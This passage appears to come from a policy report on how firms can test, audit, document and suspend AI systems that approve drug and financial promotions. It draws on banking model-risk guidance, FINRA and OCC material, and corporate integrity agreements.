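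A firm could have two experts judge each promotion separately, write down the rule they relied on, and only then discuss their differences. If they still disagree, a third expert can decide. Some cases will remain debatable, like the Beyfortus emails that divided FDA and specialists in drug advertising law, and forcing a verdict on these would make the test look more precise than it is. Suppose a reference set has 30 clear violations and 10 disputed ones, and the reviewer catches 28 of the clear ones and 4 of the disputed ones. Its catch rate is 93 percent without the disputed cases and 80 percent with them, and the firm should report both.

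If a model supplies the agreed verdicts instead, its errors can distort the measured catch rate. *Impact of Label Noise from Large Language Models Generated Annotations* (2025) calculated this effect for tests of medical diagnosis. When 10 percent of patients had the disease, labels from a model that correctly identified 90 percent of the sick and 95 percent of the healthy could make the measured catch rate wrong by as much as 37 percentage points.

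The same thing would happen with the 10,000 promotions. A model with those error rates would correctly label 900 of the violations but also mark 450 compliant promotions as violations. If its errors were independent of the automated reviewer's, the reviewer would flag 855 of those 1,350, and its measured catch rate would be 63 percent instead of 90. If the two models tended to miss the same violations, the measured rate would be higher, because the labelling model would mark many of the reviewer's misses as compliant.

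## Which oversight keeps an automated approver accountable?

Measuring an automated approver's errors protects patients and investors only if somebody acts on the results. The approver is accountable if someone outside the approving process can see its errors, has the authority to stop it, and faces some consequence for leaving it running.

An arrangement can meet one of these conditions and fail another. Meta's vetting team could see many suspect advertisers, but according to the company's documents, it could not take actions that cost more than a small share of revenue. The principal who signs 300 promotions a day can stop any of them and may lose her career over a bad one, but she doesn't have time to find the bad ones.

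At least five kinds of oversight could apply to a firm's automated approver. Nobody appears to have compared them in promotional review, so the table relies on related experiments and on how each kind works.

| Arrangement | Missed omissions | Deference | Drift | Cost | How it decays |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A person signs off on every promotion | Finds some, if the reader has the label and enough time | Highly exposed | May notice odd verdicts, but readers' own criteria also shift | Rises with every promotion | Each reading gets shorter |
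| People read risky promotions and sample the rest | Finds some in the risky group, mostly just counts them elsewhere | Lower if readers judge before seeing the verdict | Detects large changes slowly | Moderate | Fewer promotions count as risky, and samples run late |
| Independent tests before use and after each change | Finds the kinds that the test includes | Doesn't measure it unless people take the test too | Good for model updates, poor for outdated rules | Mostly fixed | The test leaks or goes out of date |
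| Regulators or outside auditors check | Finds some in the few promotions they read | Low, because they don't start from the firm's verdict | Good for outdated rules | Low until a settlement, then high | Visits become rarer or narrower |
| Firms publish error rates | Helps only if omissions have their own figure | No direct effect | Shows changes between reports | Low, apart from legal risk | Firms choose easier tests |

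### Reading everything, or only the risky part

The evidence for having a person approve every promotion is discouraging. FINRA staff found 10 percent of filed communications noncompliant after first use, even though principals should already have approved them. If a firm publishes more without hiring more principals, they spend less time reading each promotion, but their signatures look the same.

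The International Council for Derivative Trading (ICFDT) argues that firms now communicate at machine speed and that uniform approval spreads a principal's attention too evenly. It cites the 172,898 communications that FINRA reviewed over three years, but that averages only about 100 a year for each firm that filed, and many filed only a handful. The true volumes are higher because firms also publish much that they don't file. Still, a small broker with a few dozen advertisements a year can have a principal read each one properly.

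A larger firm can have people read all its high-risk promotions and a random sample of the rest. The sample measures the errors in the low-risk group but prevents few of them. If experts read 300 of 7,000 low-risk promotions, about 96 percent of the violations in that group will stay in circulation.

The limits of this arrangement loosen over time. After a year without recorded problems, the marketing team can ask to move another category into the low-risk group. Someone may postpone the sample in a busy month, and nothing visibly goes wrong. The sample must also come from everything the firm published. Arroyave, in *Comment on Regulatory Notice 26-14*, points out that AI can't review or audit messages the firm never captured, and thinks FINRA has understated the cost of capturing them across so many platforms.

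### Supervising the model

The commenter who called reviewing one AI-written message among ten thousand "theater" wants FINRA to borrow from model risk management, the discipline by which banks control the models they use for decisions such as lending. The commenter makes four proposals:

- Before using a system, the firm tests it against the standards in FINRA's rule, including those on prohibited claims, misleading performance figures and omitted risks.
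- Once the system is running, the firm monitors its output for the same failures, with set thresholds for escalation.
- People read the high-risk communications and sample the others.
- Staff who are independent of the desk that uses the system assess it, and the firm documents its known failures for examiners.

All four proposals would suit an automated approver and make its errors much easier to see. They would do less to establish authority and consequences, because the firm would choose its own thresholds and no specific person would have the power to switch the system off.

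The comment relies on SR 26-2, guidance that three US banking agencies issued in April 2026 to replace a version from 2011. It is an awkward authority for this purpose because a footnote in the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) excludes generative and agentic AI as "novel and rapidly evolving". The guidance is also meant mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. Regulators won't criticize a bank just for ignoring it, but they can still act if poor control of models leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law.

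It is also less strict about independence than the comment suggests. People who challenge a model need to be independent enough to stay objective, but the quality of validation depends on its rigour "rather than on organizational structure".

### What a firm can borrow from SR 26-2

The exclusion doesn't prevent a broker or drug company from using the methods. SR 26-2 ties the amount of scrutiny to a model's materiality, which reflects how much depends on its output and what the output is for. Models that help a bank meet regulatory requirements generally count as riskier. On that basis, software needs heavy scrutiny when it replaces a principal as approver and much less when it only suggests wording.

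The guidance also recommends fresh analysis when a bank extends a model to a new use. A firm that turns its pre-screen into an approver is putting it to a new use, even if the code hasn't changed. Its earlier tests may have shown that the software and the human readers together missed few violations. Once the firm removes the readers, it needs to know what the software misses alone.

Under SR 26-2, validators examine whether a model's design makes sense, compare its output with what later happened, and keep monitoring it as conditions change. Nobody can check a language model's design as they would check a formula, but the guidance allows other methods, such as comparing the model with other models. Validators can also check practical details, such as whether the reviewer of the Ostrivane page receives the whole label and whether an unreadable answer counts as a pass.

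Checking a model's outputs against later events is much harder in advertising review than in lending. If a bank's model predicts that 2 percent of borrowers will default, the bank eventually learns how many did. A misleading brochure that passes review produces no such event, so the firm has to create the evidence with audits and planted violations. A firm that copied a bank's validation procedures without this step would not know its false-pass rate.

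SR 26-2 calls the work of good critics "effective challenge", which requires expertise, enough independence, and the standing to get changes made. For Ostrivane, the critic could be a physician who doesn't report to marketing and whose objection keeps the approver switched off until somebody answers it. A junior analyst who can only send a memo would meet the first two requirements at most.

The guidance applies the same principles to models that a bank buys. The vendor may withhold its code and data, but the bank should still try to understand the model's design and performance, and keep checking that it works. Banks should also consider risks that several models share. If a firm's drafting tool, approver and auditing model all run on the same underlying model, they can share a weakness that good test results for each one don't reveal.

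The cost of validation is mostly fixed, since a firm needs much the same test for 500 promotions as for 50,000. The cost per promotion is therefore low for a large drug company and high for a small broker, which may do better to have its principal keep reviewing promotions. Tests become less reliable when the people who adjust the prompt see the planted violations, or when nobody updates the agreed verdicts after a regulator changes its position. Validators can also come under pressure if they report to the executive who promised savings from the tool.

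### The guidance that followed

When the agencies issued SR 26-2, they also planned to ask for information on banks' use of generative and agentic AI, according to *Model Risk Management* (2026) by the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, an opinion article in American Banker, approved of dropping a framework that didn't fit language models but criticised the agencies for not replacing it.

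The OCC partly filled the gap on 4 November 2026 with *Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework for its examiners. It covers ordinary generative and agentic AI, which the agency now calls "super intelligence" after an executive order.

Under the framework, risk depends on consequences rather than technical sophistication. In an example from the OCC (2026), a simple rules-based agent that can start transactions may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps with internal drafts. By the same reasoning, a model that approves ads is riskier than a better model that only pre-screens them.

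Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) describes a framework that distinguishes a person who approves an output before use from one who monitors the system and can intervene in practice. A principal who samples advertisements two weeks after publication does neither for those advertisements, since the public has already seen them. The framework also suggests monitoring rare events that could cause serious harm as well as average performance. This suits promotional review because an approver with an excellent average can still pass an advertisement that omits a boxed warning.

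None of this is binding. Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026) reports that the OCC set no expectations for banks and doesn't expect them to assess themselves against the framework. State bank examiners have their own list of questions, documents and risk tiers, according to Pape's *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (2026). Neither the OCC framework nor the state list is written for drug companies or brokers.

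### Regulators and outside reviewers

An outsider can notice that a firm's whole standard is wrong, which the firm's own staff may miss if they all work from the same library. *U.S. bank regulators are making AI a core focus* (Tolomia, 2026) reports that bank regulators have begun to ask about AI in every routine examination, including vendors and kill switches.

Such attention can fade quickly. In August 2026, federal regulators told bank examiners to concentrate on material financial risks "rather than process and documentation concerns", according to Law360's *OCC, FDIC Raise Bar For Examiners To Criticize Banks*. If an automated approver keeps no logs, that is only a documentation concern until someone finds a misleading advertisement it approved. Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* reports that the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee wants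 the regulators to scrap these limits, partly because she thinks they could obstruct oversight of AI-related risks.

Some American drug companies have had much closer supervision. When a health care company settles a federal fraud case, it may sign a corporate integrity agreement with the inspector general of the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS-OIG). The company accepts obligations that typically last five years, and in return HHS-OIG agrees not to seek its exclusion from Medicare, Medicaid and other federal programmes, according to HHS-OIG's *Corporate Integrity Agreements*. Exclusion could ruin a drug company, and HHS-OIG can also impose monetary penalties for breaches of the agreement.

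Under a corporate integrity agreement, a company hires an independent review organisation. Control Risks' *Understanding corporate integrity agreements* describes a review of the company's systems, followed in later years by annual tests of sampled transactions. For an automated approver, the reviewers could first check what the model receives and who can override it, then read a sample of the promotions it approved.

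Under new terms in the 2026 template, the board must hire an independent compliance expert and respond to the expert's report, and that response goes to the inspector general every year (Barnes & Thornburg's *OIG Overhauls Corporate Integrity Agreements* (2026)). The compliance officer can't report to the legal or finance departments and meets the board at least quarterly without management present (Arnold & Porter's *Inside OIG's New CIA Template* (2026)). A compliance officer who discovered that an approver was failing to catch omissions could therefore report this directly to people who could stop it.

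This arrangement comes closest to meeting all three conditions for accountability, but evidence that it works is thin. Pfizer signed an agreement in 2004 after a case about its marketing of the epilepsy drug Neurontin. In 2009 it signed another to settle allegations of illegal promotion, including during part of the first agreement's term. Pfizer's record shows that having reviewers doesn't guarantee compliance, though we can't tell from one company how much worse things would have been without them.

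The agreements also reach few companies. The inspector general signed 15 in 2025, according to Bass, Berry & Sims' *HHS-OIG Year in Review*, and some concern billing or kickbacks rather than advertising. The company pays the reviewers, so it has reason to keep their work narrow. Control Risks, a consultancy, advises companies to keep reviewers within the agreed scope because going beyond it can raise the cost significantly. If that scope is limited to payments to doctors, the reviewers may never look at the software that approves advertisements.

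### Published error rates

If firms or vendors published how many violations their reviewers missed, buyers could avoid the bad reviewers and regulators would know where to look. No firm appears to do this for promotional review. Voluntary figures might have the same flaw as Google's 99 percent, which probably leaves out the violations Google never detected.

A firm also has good reason not to publish its approver's true error rate. If it announced that the approver missed 40 percent of omissions, an investor's lawyer would quote the number in a lawsuit. Firms might report more honestly if they reported confidentially to a regulator, which could then publish industry totals. An outsider would need to control the test, because a firm that writes its own can improve its score by planting easier violations.

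The nearest existing duty is in the new corporate integrity agreements. According to Arnold & Porter, a company must disclose whether it used generative AI in its compliance programme or its reports to the inspector general, explain how, and verify the accuracy of any content AI helped produce. The company doesn't have to report an error rate.

### The record of an approval

Every form of oversight depends on records, except reading the promotion before use. An investigator trying to explain a false pass would need more than the logs and model versions that FINRA suggests keeping. The table uses invented entries for the half-corrected Ostrivane page.

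| What to keep | Example | What it could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| The exact promotion | Web page, version 3, with images and layout | Whether the public saw what the model checked |
| Model version and settings | The vendor's 4 May release | Whether an update changed the standard |
| Full prompt and source documents | Instructions, current label, two past approvals | Whether an earlier mistake influenced the verdict |
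| Rules checked, with any failures | 41 of 43 checked, two answers unreadable | Whether the page passed by default |
| Verdict and reason for each rule | "Approved use appears in full prescribing information" | That the model accepted a hidden omission |
| Overrides | Marketing manager dismissed a flag on the headline | Who let it through, and why |
| Person responsible | Head of regulatory affairs allowed web pages to skip human review | Who could have prevented this |

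The last row matters most when no person has read the promotion. With no principal to name, the record should name the person who decided that this category could go out unread. Naming whoever uploaded the file would blame the wrong person. The American Banker article suggests a good test, which is whether a bank could name the human accountable for each AI agent "without making a phone call first".

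The reason a model gives for its verdict may not reflect how it reached that verdict, so the firm should keep enough records to run the check again. Once the vendor retires the model, though, the firm has only the stored output. In *Comment on Regulatory Notice 26-14*, Collins asked FINRA how firms should document risk-based supervision. A list of the records to keep would be a reasonable start.

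### When to suspend automatic approval

The firm should decide in advance what will stop the approver, because once a campaign is waiting there will always be a reason to let it run. The person with the power to stop it should not work for marketing or for the team that operates the tool. Automatic approval should end, for the affected promotions at least, when any of these happens:

- Someone changes the model, the prompt or the requirement library, and nobody has repeated the tests.
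- The approver misses more planted violations of an important kind than the firm allows.
- An audit, a complaint or a regulator reveals a false pass that could seriously harm someone.
- A regulator changes a rule, or objects to a kind of claim that the approver has been passing.
- Logs are missing, or the scheduled audit is late.

The limit on missed violations has to allow for chance. Suppose the approver normally misses 10 percent of violations. Each month the firm plants 100 violations and suspends approval if the approver misses 17 or more. An unchanged approver would fail about one test in 50. If its true miss rate rose to 20 percent, it would fail about four times in five. A stricter limit would detect the decline sooner but would also cause more needless suspensions.

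Requiring a firm to stop publishing when an audit is late gives managers a reason to pay for checking, though it may look petty. Without that rule, a firm that would have to stop if it found errors could keep publishing by not looking for them.

When a firm suspends an automated approver, it needs enough qualified people to review new promotions and recheck those the approver has passed since its last good test. If the firm has dismissed these reviewers to save money, it cannot suspend the approver without also suspending its advertising, and the person with the power to do so will be under heavy pressure not to.

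### Could full human sign-off be worse?

The best case against requiring a signature on every promotion is that it uses scarce attention badly and the firm learns nothing from it. Suppose the approver passes 8,200 promotions a year, 100 of which break the rules. A principal who reviews each one for 96 seconds before signing will spend about 219 hours a year. If an error takes five minutes to find on average, then by the formula in Lijo's *Counting the Bandages* she would catch 27 of the 100, assuming that the model's clean report didn't make her less careful.

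She could instead spend 200 hours reading the 1,200 high-risk promotions for ten minutes each. If 36 of the violations were among them, she would catch 31. That is only slightly more, but these violations are the most likely to hurt someone.

Testing could work even better. In the earlier example, 80 of the approver's 100 misses were omissions, because it caught only 60 percent of omissions. Suppose the firm spent the 219 hours testing the approver and writing lists of critical facts for its products. If that raised the catch rate for omissions to 80 percent, it would prevent 40 false passes and continue to prevent them the next year, though it would also produce more false flags. The signatures would not change the approver, and they might delay its repair, because managers who see a name on every promotion have less reason to ask for a test.

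One objection to replacing a principal's signature with testing is that the argument for it compares a hurried principal with a diligent tester, and many firms will not test diligently. FINRA's *Regulatory Notice 26-14* (2026) would let a broker drop most signatures without requiring its automated approver to catch any set share of noncompliant ads. A broker that did so and tested its approver badly would have replaced a weak check with almost no check.

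Tests also include only the violations that someone thought to plant, while a person who reads the whole promotion may notice something new. A model's mistakes can spread faster than a principal's, because one bad edit to the prompt can make the model miss the same omission in every brochure the firm publishes that day. A tired principal also makes mistakes, but her reading speed limits how many.

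These objections seem strong enough to put the burden of proof on the firm. It should keep human sign-off until it can show an outsider how often its automated approver misses each important kind of violation, and then remove sign-off one category at a time. British drug companies would have to keep their human signatories in any case. Wherever people still sign, the firm should plant violations in their queue as well, because it can't know whether the approver is better or worse than its principals until it has tested both the same way.
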